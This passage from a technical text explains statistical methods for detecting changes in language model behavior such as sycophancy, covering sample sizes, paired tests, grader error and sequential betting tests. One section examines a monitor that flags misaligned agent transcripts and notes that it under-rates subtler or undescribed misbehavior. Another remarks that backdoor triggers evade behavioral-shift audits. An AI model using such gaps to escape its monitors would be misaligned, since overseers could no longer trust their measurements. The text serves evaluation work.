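Uneven failure rates across prompts also weaken the evidence from a clean sample, meaning one with no failures. If 1 percent of replies fail, the chance of a clean sample is 0.7 percent for 500 independent conversations. For 10 replies to each of 50 prompts with r = 0.3, the chance is 11 percent under the beta-binomial model, because the failures concentrate on a few prompts that the sample may not include. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean sample rises from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

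Putting the effective sample size of 135 into the rule of three would give a bound of 2.2 percent, which is too high for this case. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly. But a clean sample gives no information about r, so the tester must take a value from other data or assume one.

### Changes in the mix of topics

A change in the mix of prompts can also mislead a tester who never repeats a prompt. If sycophancy is more common on relationship questions, as it was in Anthropic's guidance conversations, a larger share of those questions can raise the measured rate even if the update changed nothing.

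A change in the mix of prompts can also hide a real increase. Suppose an update raises the rate from 25 to 30 percent on prompts about relationships and from 7 to 10 percent on all other prompts. If half of the old model's prompts were about relationships but only 12 percent of the new model's were, the observed rate falls from 16 to about 12 percent, even though the rate rose in both groups.

Sampling more conversations does not reduce this error, because it comes from how the tester chose the prompts. The tester can calculate each model's rate on each topic and average the rates using the same topic weights for both models, but this corrects only for differences in the labeled topics. Giving both models the same prompts makes the two samples match on every property of the prompts, including topic, length and tone.

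The size of the overall change still depends on the mix of prompts. If an update raises the sycophancy rate from 25 to 50 percent on relationship questions and doesn't change it on other prompts, the overall rate rises by 3 points when relationship questions are 12 percent of the prompts and by 12.5 points when they are half.

### Paired comparisons and McNemar's test

Using the same prompts also makes it possible to compare the results prompt by prompt, which is called a paired comparison. Suppose a tester gives 218 prompts to both models, collects one reply to each from each model, and gets these results:

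| | New model sycophantic | New model not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Old model sycophantic | 9 | 2 |
| Old model not sycophantic | 13 | 194 |

The old model is sycophantic on 11 prompts and the new one on 22. The 203 prompts on which the models agree contribute nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the 15 on which they disagree. If the update did not change the rate, each of these 15 was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks whether 13 against 2 is too uneven for fair coins. If b prompts show the behavior only with the new model and c only with the old one, the test divides the difference by its standard error:

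z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is 11/√15, or 2.84, which is above the threshold of 1.96. The exact coin-toss probabilities are safer with counts this small, and they give a p-value of 0.007. A z-test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of 0.046 for the same replies.

The sample size depends on the share of prompts on which the models differ, d. For a true change of δ,

n = [1.96 · √d + 0.842 · √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

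For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, this gives:

| Only the new model sycophantic | Only the old model sycophantic | Models differ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 155 |
| 6% | 1% | 7% | 218 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 312 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 14% | 438 |

The models differ on 14 percent of prompts if their failures are unrelated, and pairing then saves nothing compared with the unpaired figure of 435. The saving is largest when the new model fails wherever the old one did and on some further prompts. With 218 prompts, the tester holds 436 conversations in total instead of 870. (The exact version of the test has slightly less power, about 78 percent at 218 prompts.)

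Anthropic found that frontier models' scores on the same questions usually correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, a correlation of 0.31 means the models differ on 10 percent of prompts, and a correlation of 0.54 means they differ on 7 percent. The figures of 312 and 218 are therefore plausible, though Anthropic measured these correlations on popular tests of ability. A tester can estimate d from a pilot or from an earlier pair of models.

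Random variation between replies to the same prompt limits how much pairing can help. If a model's rate is 5 percent and r is 0.3, two runs of that model on the same prompts will give different results on 6.7 percent of them. If two models each have a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the correlation between their results cannot exceed 0.3 with one reply per prompt. The models will then differ on at least 10 percent of prompts, so the figure of 218 cannot be achieved.

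Collecting several replies to each prompt reduces this luck. The tester then averages each model's replies to a prompt, takes the difference between the two averages, and treats the differences as the data. Miller's sample-size formula covers this case:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference between the models from prompt to prompt, σ² is the average variance of a model's replies to one prompt, and K is the number of replies. With r = 0.3 for both models, a rise from 5 to 10 percent requires the following numbers of prompts per model:

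| Design | One reply per prompt | Ten replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 432 | 160 |
| Same prompts, with a correlation of 0.7 between the models' true rates | 346 | 74 |
| Same prompts, with a correlation of 1 | 309 | 37 |

Repeated replies are a poor substitute for new prompts when measuring a single model or comparing two models on different prompts, but they can be nearly as good in a paired comparison. If the update changes the rates for all prompts in a similar way, 370 replies to 37 prompts are as informative as 309 replies to 309 prompts, because pairing removes most of the effect of differences between prompts. The advantage shrinks if the update affects some prompts much more than others. The bell-curve approximation behind the formula is also less reliable with as few as 37 prompts.

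### Miller's recommendations and later revisions

Much of current practice follows Miller's 2024 paper, which brought methods from the social sciences to language model tests. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score, adjusting it when questions come in related groups, averaging several replies per question, analyzing paired differences, and calculating power in advance.

A clustered standard error adjusts for related questions. It adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of results from the same group, so it grows when results within a group agree. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, Miller found that the clustered error was 1.88 times the usual one. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28, close to the value in the 50-prompt example. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error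 was three times the usual one.

Miller's example of pairing understates the benefit because of a slip. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5. Miller says that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but Miller's formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half. The number of questions required in the example therefore falls from 969 to about 727.

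Bowyer and colleagues raise a more serious objection about small samples. In their simulations, clustered standard errors and the usual paired methods both gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Only Bayesian methods that modeled the structure of the data came close to the stated coverage. For grouped questions, they used a beta-binomial model with priors on the overall rate and on how much the groups vary. This matters for a team with 50 prompts or fewer, because the number of prompts limits the method no matter how many replies the team collects. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of refusals, was similarly cautious with its 840 replies to variants of only 20 items. It based its main results on a paired test with one value per item and used clustered errors only as a check.

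Others have extended Miller's methods. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals by resampling whole groups of related replies, which preserves the correlation within each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) derives the paired and clustered tests from a single statistical model that can also compare more than two language models.

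Paired comparisons still need to be adjusted for groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated design effects for paired differences on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test covering 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median design effect across nine pairs of closely ranked models was 1.88, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5 because its models differed mainly in certain subjects. With groups this large, a correlation of just 0.036 can produce that figure. An update that makes a model more sycophantic only about relationships could also produce a large design effect.

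Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, combined most of these methods in a test for changes in behavior. One prompt set tested whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs. It had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and Kaplan treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units. Kaplan also sampled every version of each model twice and compared the two samples, which should differ only by chance. The 95 percent intervals for these differences excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

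With 80 percent power, the smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95 percent of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it less often. Even with identical prompts, readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so both models in a comparison should run on the same server.

Prompt wording and the choice of automatic grader add further uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70 percent too small in tests of safety and political ideology, so the corrected errors were two to three times as large. Collecting more conversations with the same wording and grader would not reduce the uncertainty from those choices.

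## Mistakes in labeling the behavior

A sycophantic conversation counts toward the measured rate only if a human tester or automatic grader marks it as sycophantic. Both miss some cases and mark some harmless replies by mistake. These errors can more than double the number of conversations needed to detect a rise in the rate from 5 to 10 percent. When a failure is rare, harmless replies marked by mistake can make up most of the reported cases.

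### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity, which engineers often call recall, is the share of true cases that the labeler marks. Specificity is the share of clean conversations that the labeler leaves unmarked. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. All three terms apply whether the labeler is a person or a language model.

If the true behavior rate is p, the labeler reports

reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

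Suppose a grader has 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. If the true rate of sycophancy is 5 percent, then in every 100 conversations the grader flags, on average, 4 of the 5 sycophantic ones and 4.75 of the 95 others, so the measured rate is 8.75 percent. If the true rate doubles to 10 percent, the measured rate rises to 12.5 percent, an increase of only about 43 percent.

Putting the reported rates into the sample-size formula shows what this costs:

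| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rates (true rates 5% and 10%) | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 80% | 100% | 4% and 8% | 553 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.5% and 5% | 906 |
| 100% | 95% | 9.75% and 14.5% | 741 |
| 80% | 95% | 8.75% and 12.5% | 1,059 |
| 80% | 90% | 13.5% and 17% | 1,656 |

The third row could describe a careful human tester who never marks a clean conversation as sycophantic but notices only half of the sycophantic replies. Wrongly marking 5 percent of clean conversations increases the number of conversations needed more than missing 20 percent of sycophantic ones does, because clean conversations are much more common.

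Label errors multiply the difference between the models' measured rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. For the grader with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, J is 0.75, so the 5-point rise becomes 3.75 points. This alone raises the requirement from 435 to about 773 conversations per model, and the extra noise from false positives accounts for the rest of the increase. A team that used this grader but planned for perfect labels would sample 435 conversations per model and have about 43 percent power instead of 80 percent.

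*Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a similar loss in a clinical trial of 2,512 patients, in which a text classifier labels the outcome. With perfect labels, the trial could detect a difference as small as 5.4 percentage points. This minimum grows at an increasing rate as sensitivity or specificity falls, though it stays under 10 points when both are 80 percent. Hársfalvi and Reiczigel argue in *The effect of misclassification on sample size* that researchers should allow for such errors when they choose the sample size, because correcting for them afterward cannot recover the lost power.

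If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, label errors don't cause extra false alarms. When an update doesn't change the behavior rate, the measured rate is 8.75 percent for both models.

### False positives and rare behaviors

Suppose a failure occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations, and a grader has 80 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate. In 100,000 conversations, the grader flags 80 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 clean conversations. Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, or about 7 percent, are real failures, and the reported failure rate is nearly 11 times the true one.

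*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the share of flags that are real, called the positive predictive value:

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Increasing the sensitivity to 100 percent would raise this share only from 7 to 9 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 44 percent.

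False positives also make changes harder to detect. If the failure rate doubles to 0.2 percent, the reported rate rises only from 1.08 to 1.16 percent. Detecting this increase takes about 278,000 conversations per model, compared with 23,500 if the labels were perfect.

If someone rereads the flags and removes all the false positives, the labeling still misses 20 percent of failures, but about 29,400 conversations per model are enough. The grader would flag about 660 of the 58,800 conversations from both models, which a few people could read in a week. Rereading flags does not recover the failures that the grader missed. If a labeler with 50 percent sensitivity finds no failures in 50 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 12 percent instead of 6.

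### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.5

Few developers publish the sensitivity of their graders. OpenAI did for a monitor it used in testing GPT-5.5. The monitor reads transcripts of AI agents doing coding work inside the company and rates any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. To measure its sensitivity, OpenAI took 21 real transcripts it had labeled as severity 3 and ran the monitor on each ten times. The monitor rated them 3 or higher in 205 of 210 runs (97.6 percent).

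Ten runs on one transcript mostly measure how consistent the monitor is on that transcript, so the effective sample size of the 210 runs could be close to 21. If all 210 runs were independent, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the sensitivity would be about 94.5 to 99.0 percent.

The monitor might always miss some type of severe transcript. None of the 21 transcripts is of that type, because one such transcript would have produced ten misses and there were only five in total. By the exact version of the rule of three, a type that never appears among 21 transcripts could still make up 13 percent of all severe ones. The test therefore supports the claim that the monitor catches most severe cases like these, but it can't show that the sensitivity is above 90 percent.

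OpenAI does not say how it found the 21 transcripts. Its staff mainly review transcripts the monitor has already rated 3 or 4. If the 21 came from that process, cases the monitor tends to miss would be underrepresented, and the 97.6 percent figure would be too high.

The sensitivity also depends on how clear the cases are. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI labeled as borderline severity 3, the monitor gave a 3 or higher only 69 percent of the time, though it gave a 2 or higher 98.2 percent of the time. If an update made a model's misbehavior less blatant without making it rarer, the number of transcripts rated 3 would fall, and the model would seem to have improved.

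Behavior that the monitor's instructions don't describe is even harder to label correctly. OpenAI removed the description of a category from the instructions and reran the monitor on examples from that category. Without the description, the monitor would still rate 95 percent of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it would rate fewer than half at 3.

When OpenAI used the monitor to compare models, the severity 3 rate was 0.01 percent for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The reported rate includes false positives, so the monitor's false-positive rate at severity 3 cannot have been much above 0.01 percent. Even a rate that low could account for every flag, and knowing the monitor's sensitivity is not enough to determine how many flags were real.

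### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A team that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can work backward from the reported rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen gave the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is:

p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

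For the grader with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, a reported 12.5 percent becomes (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75, or 10 percent.

The correction can change a published rate substantially. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9 percent of guidance conversations, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Anthropic staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand, but the post doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity. If sensitivity were 80 percent and specificity 95 percent, the true rate would be 5.3 percent. With the same sensitivity and no false positives, it would be 11.3 percent.

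The correction divides both the difference between the models and its standard error by 0.75. Their ratio stays the same, so the correction does not restore lost power, and the test still needs 1,059 conversations per model.

It also adds uncertainty, because the team has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a validation set, a sample of conversations that people have labeled carefully. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

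[q(1 − q)/n + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here q is the reported rate in n conversations, p is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and the validation set contains m true cases and r clean ones. For an uncommon behavior, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and p² is close to 0, so the specificity matters most.

In a worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. Corrected for the test's errors, the rate is 2.4 percent with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the usual 95 percent interval runs from below zero to almost 10 percent. About four fifths of the variance comes from measuring specificity on only 32 women.

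A bigger main sample does not reduce the uncertainty about the labeler's error rates. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses a Spanish survey in which about 5 percent of 61,075 people tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The test's specificity was estimated at 100 percent, with an interval down to 96.5 percent. With the estimated sensitivity of 82.1 percent, the corrected rate is 6.1 percent if the specificity is 100 percent and 1.9 percent if it is 96.5 percent. The paper adds that the correction often gives negative rates, which happens whenever the reported rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate.

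### Using the hand labels directly

If people have to label a validation set anyway, they could ignore the grader and estimate the rate from their own labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out that the corrected grader does better than those labels alone when the true rate is near 50 percent and the grader is accurate. They measured seven language-model judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two replies. None was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone, although one of the weaker judges was accurate enough on an easier test.

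The correction worked as intended in simulations with 1,000 graded items and 200 hand-labeled ones. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, while intervals from the raw grades almost never did.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the hand labels and uses the grader to refine them:

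estimate = hand-labeled rate + λ × (reported rate in the large sample − reported rate in the validation set)

If the grader flags a larger share of conversations in the large sample than in the validation set, the validation set probably contained too few true cases by chance, and the formula adjusts the estimate upward. The original method sets λ to 1. PPI++, a later version, chooses the λ with the smallest variance, so it gives little weight to a poor grader. Chen and colleagues prove that even the original version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

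For a model with a true rate of 10 percent, the grader from the earlier example, 1,059 graded conversations and a random validation set of 200 more, the formulas give these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.2 points |

In this case, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse than one that ignores the 1,059 grades. Lee and colleagues defend Rogan–Gladen for validation sets to which teams have deliberately added examples of the behavior. Teams often do this because a random set contains few examples of an uncommon behavior. The behavior is then more common in the validation set than in the large sample, which biases prediction-powered inference but not Rogan–Gladen, provided that the grader is equally accurate on both sets. PPI++ therefore seems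 the better choice for a random validation set and Rogan–Gladen for one with added examples.

Some companies skip the correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label more than a million items a day. Pinterest prefers to keep the published figure simple, so instead of correcting it, the company sends a random subsample to human reviewers and monitors whether the labeler's error rates drift.

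### When the grader's errors differ between models

An update can change a model's style, and a grader may make more mistakes with one style than with another. Suppose an update makes an assistant warmer but no more sycophantic, and the grader mistakes some of the warmth for flattery, so its specificity falls from 95 to 90 percent. The reported rate rises from 8.75 to 13.5 percent, a larger increase than if sycophancy had actually doubled. With 1,059 conversations per model, the test would wrongly indicate a change in sycophancy about 94 percent of the time.

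A change in the grader's accuracy can also hide a real change in behavior. If sycophancy doubles to 10 percent but becomes subtler, so that the grader's sensitivity falls from 80 to 42.5 percent, the reported rate stays at 8.75 percent.

On OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, the failure rate appeared to rise from 5.7 percent with GPT-5.4 to 13.2 percent with GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It also measured an increase in fabricated facts, but suspects that removing personal details from the conversations causes false positives at different rates for the two models.

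Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how far this can go. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro. A larger model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. The judge accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's, and it accepted most of the wrong answers from both. Fiedler used a third of the questions for validation and the rest to compare the models:

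| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judgments | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, hand labels for each model | +14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw judgments put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the judge's error rates on the other model made the result worse. Only PPI++ gave the right direction, but its estimate was three times the true lead. This judge was unusually poor, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma, and a good sycophancy grader should do much better. But on mathematics questions, where J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, the raw judgments still put Gemma a significant 4.6 points behind when the models were practically tied.

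Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and weakening the claim if either differs between models. Checking whether the false-positive rate has risen from 5 to 10 percent is the same statistical problem as checking for that rise in sycophancy, so it takes 435 conversations per model that have been hand-labeled as not sycophantic. A team that has labeled that many can test whether sycophancy has doubled from the hand labels alone.

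## Stopping early and watching many behaviors at once

A tester who plans 435 conversations per model will rarely wait for the last one before looking at the counts. If the new model has been sycophantic much more often after 100, the tester may be tempted to stop there and report a rise. The same tester is probably also checking for refusals, invented facts and anything else that seems odd. Each extra look at the data and each extra behavior is another chance to get a significant result by luck, so false alarms become more common than the 5 percent the tester agreed to.

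### Checking the tally along the way

Even if the update changed nothing, the observed difference between the models drifts up and down as conversations come in, and at any one moment it has about a 5 percent chance of being large enough to look significant. A tester who checks five times and stops at the first significant result will report a change if any of the five checks is significant, even if the difference would have shrunk again by the end.

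Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the false-alarm rates for evenly spaced looks at the 5 percent level, and the stricter level that each look must use to bring the overall rate back to 5 percent:

| Looks at the data | False alarms if each look uses 5% | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
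| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five separate tests on fresh data would give a false alarm 23 percent of the time. Five looks at one growing sample give fewer false alarms because each look reuses the earlier conversations. With ten looks the rate is 19 percent in Pocock's table, though *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives that figure for five looks. With 100 looks the rate is 37 percent, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain eventually. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports similar rates from a simulation of 20,000 trials, with 19.5 percent by the tenth look and 37.6 percent by the hundredth.

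Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, the investigators analyzed the results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules said they had none. An informal check of a language model probably resembles those trials.

Experimenters can correct for this by fixing the number of analyses in advance and using the stricter level at each. Pocock applies this method to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a trial with one analysis, but it is above the 0.0158 threshold for five, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

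For a rise in sycophancy from 5 to 10 percent, five planned looks at this level increase the maximum sample from 435 to about 535 conversations per model, with a look after every 107. But the test often ends early if the rate has doubled, so it then takes about 350 conversations per model on average, compared with about 520 if the rate hasn't changed.

Early stopping exaggerates the estimated change, as low power does. To stop at the first look, the tester has to observe a difference of almost 9 points, so further conversations give a better estimate of the size of the rise.

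### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to check after every observation. His sequential probability ratio test compares two rates, here 5 and 10 percent, and keeps a running score of which rate fits the conversations better. A sycophantic conversation is twice as likely at 10 percent as at 5, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693, to the score. A clean conversation is slightly less likely at 10 percent, so it adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054.

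The error rates determine the scores at which the test stops. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent, the tester reports a rise when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and reports no rise when it falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. At the upper limit, the conversations so far are 16 times as probable if the behavior rate is 10 percent as if it is 5 percent.

Four sycophantic conversations at the very start are enough to report a rise, since 4 × 0.693 is 2.77. In the other direction, the test stops after 29 clean conversations in a row. The tester doesn't need to compute logarithms during the test, because the limits translate into counts:

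| Conversations so far | Report a rise at | Report no rise at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or more sycophantic | not yet possible |
| 29 | 6 or more | 0 |
| 50 | 8 or more | 1 or fewer |
| 100 | 11 or more | 5 or fewer |
| 200 | 19 or more | 12 or fewer |

The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change in score per conversation. If the rate is 10 percent, the final score averages 0.80 × 2.77 − 0.20 × 1.56, or 1.91, and each conversation adds 0.0207 on average, so the test takes about 92 conversations on average. If the rate is 5 percent, it takes about 80 on average. A fixed test with the same error rates, also one-sided and with a known baseline, takes 150. Wald's approximation doesn't account for how far the last sycophantic conversation usually carries the score past the upper limit. Including this raises the averages to roughly 100 and 84 and lowers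 the false-alarm rate to about 4 percent.

Factories used the test for quality control during the Second World War, but medical researchers seldom adopted it. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the reason may be its lack of a maximum length. The paper overstates the problem when it describes the test as bound to continue forever if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. Here the test takes longest when the true rate is about 7 percent, because the score then has no tendency to rise or fall. Even at that rate, the test averages about 115 conversations by Wald's approximation, and fewer than one test in ten runs past 300. A team that needs a fixed limit can set a cap and call any test that reaches it inconclusive.

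The test's reliance on a known baseline seems a bigger problem. If the old model's rate on this tester's prompts is really 8 percent and the update changed nothing, the test will report a rise about half the time.

The savings also depend on how different the models are. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language model tests, sequential methods may need almost the whole test set when two models are similar.

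### Testing by betting

Wald's calculation can also be read as a series of bets, which makes it more flexible. Suppose the tester starts with $1 and bets that the new model is sycophantic more than 5 percent of the time. Each sycophantic conversation multiplies the money by 2, and each clean one multiplies it by 0.947. Wald's scores are the logarithms of these two multipliers. If the rate is exactly 5 percent, each bet multiplies the money by an average of 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the tester neither gains nor loses on average.

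By Ville's inequality, someone who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long they play. A tester who reports a rise only when the money reaches $20 can therefore check after every conversation and pause, extend or abandon the test at any time, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5 percent. For any other significance level α, the threshold is 1/α dollars.

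This freedom reduces power. If the rate has doubled, the money takes about 155 conversations on average to reach $20. With a cap of 150 conversations, the bet detects the doubling a little over 60 percent of the time, while the fixed test with 150 conversations detects it about 80 percent of the time. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) also criticizes betting tests in general for often losing substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. Betting suits a team that wants to keep monitoring a model, but a team that knows it can sample exactly 150 conversations should use the fixed test.

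Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test that needs no known baseline. It gives each prompt to both the old and the new model, and an automatic scorer rates each reply from 0 to 1 for the behavior. After every batch of prompts, the tester's wealth W changes as follows:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Sₜ, with Sₜ = ∏ [1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε

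The product runs over the prompts in the batch, and the wealth starts at 1. The function φ is a small neural network that sets the bet. It learns from earlier batches which scores are typical of which model, and its output stays between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative. If the two models behave identically, φ has the same average for both, so the bet is fair whatever the network has learned. The network must be fixed before the batch is used, because a network fitted to that batch could increase the wealth even when the models behave identically.

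In a yes/no version of the test, the tolerance ε is zero, and φ is −0.4 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for a clean one. Each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4 if only the new model is sycophantic and by 0.6 if only the old model is. If the models agree, the wealth stays the same. In the earlier paired example, only the new model was sycophantic on 13 prompts and only the old model on 2, so the wealth would end at 1.4¹³ × 0.6², or about 28.6, which is enough to report a change.

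The tolerance ε allows the new model to differ slightly without setting off an alarm. It is the largest acceptable difference between the models' average values of φ, for the φ that separates them best. Dividing by e^ε reduces the bettor's wealth at every bet. Richter and colleagues used 0.0038 as one tolerance, their estimate of how far a model's toxicity scores move when only sampling settings such as the temperature change. At that tolerance, the division removes about a third of the bettor's wealth over a batch of 100 prompts, so wealth can grow in the long run only if the difference is larger than the tolerance.

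In their main experiment, on toxic language, they trained three small open models (versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on harmful replies to weaken their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. They then tested every altered version against its original with a tolerance of zero, repeating each test 48 times with up to 2,000 samples each time. The test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, and it needed fewer samples for versions that had changed more.

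Comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds, gave false-alarm rates below 5 percent. These comparisons had only 24 repeats each, so a rate of 4.2 percent means one false alarm. In an additional check, one altered version of Llama 3 compared with itself gave two false alarms out of 24, or 8 percent. A true rate of 5 percent would produce two or more about a third of the time. Ville's inequality is therefore stronger support for the test's false-alarm rate than these experiments are.

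The same applies to the comparison with an ordinary test repeated after every batch. For two of the three models, that test gave false alarms in 8.3 percent of runs, again two out of 24. Pocock's table would suggest a much higher rate with up to 160 looks. The ordinary test may have given fewer false alarms here because it didn't account for both models having answered the same prompts.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. If the prompts never include the trigger, the two models' scores look alike and the test has no difference to detect.

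Later work has extended betting to testers who choose their prompts as they go. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that practitioners often check only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on the last. Such a sample can't measure the model's average performance, but it can test the claim that the model meets a required standard on every sizable group of prompts. If that claim is true, no choice of groups lets the tester profit from betting on failures. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion within 20 observations. A tester who wins these bets has shown that some group of prompts falls short, but still doesn't know how often users will encounter the problem.

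Betting can also reduce the amount of hand labeling. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses an automatic judge to choose which prompts people should label, until the labels show whether accuracy improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. To correct for the judge's choices, the method gives rarely chosen prompts extra weight. If it rarely chose prompts on which the judge is 99 percent sure, one surprising label could lose the bettor all its money. The bettor would have to keep every bet small to prevent this, which would slow the test down. The design therefore labels a prompt more often if the judge could be badly wrong about it. It needed fewer labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two question-answering datasets. These tests measured accuracy, but the same calculation would work for sycophancy.

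A team that wants to estimate a rate rather than test for a change can stop when its interval is narrow enough, as in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). This rule doesn't wait for a significant difference, but it can still favor low estimates when the behavior is uncommon. Suppose the team is measuring sycophancy and stops once a 95 percent Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is 10 percentage points wide. It would stop after 34 conversations if none were sycophantic, which happens 17 percent of the time when the true rate is 5 percent. If about a tenth were sycophantic, the team would need roughly 140 conversations. Setting a minimum sample size avoids most of this problem.

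### Testing many behaviors at once

An update to a language model can change more than sycophancy, so a team may grade the same conversations for twenty behaviors. If none of the rates has changed and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The chance is only 25 percent for twenty looks at one behavior, because each look reuses the data from earlier looks.

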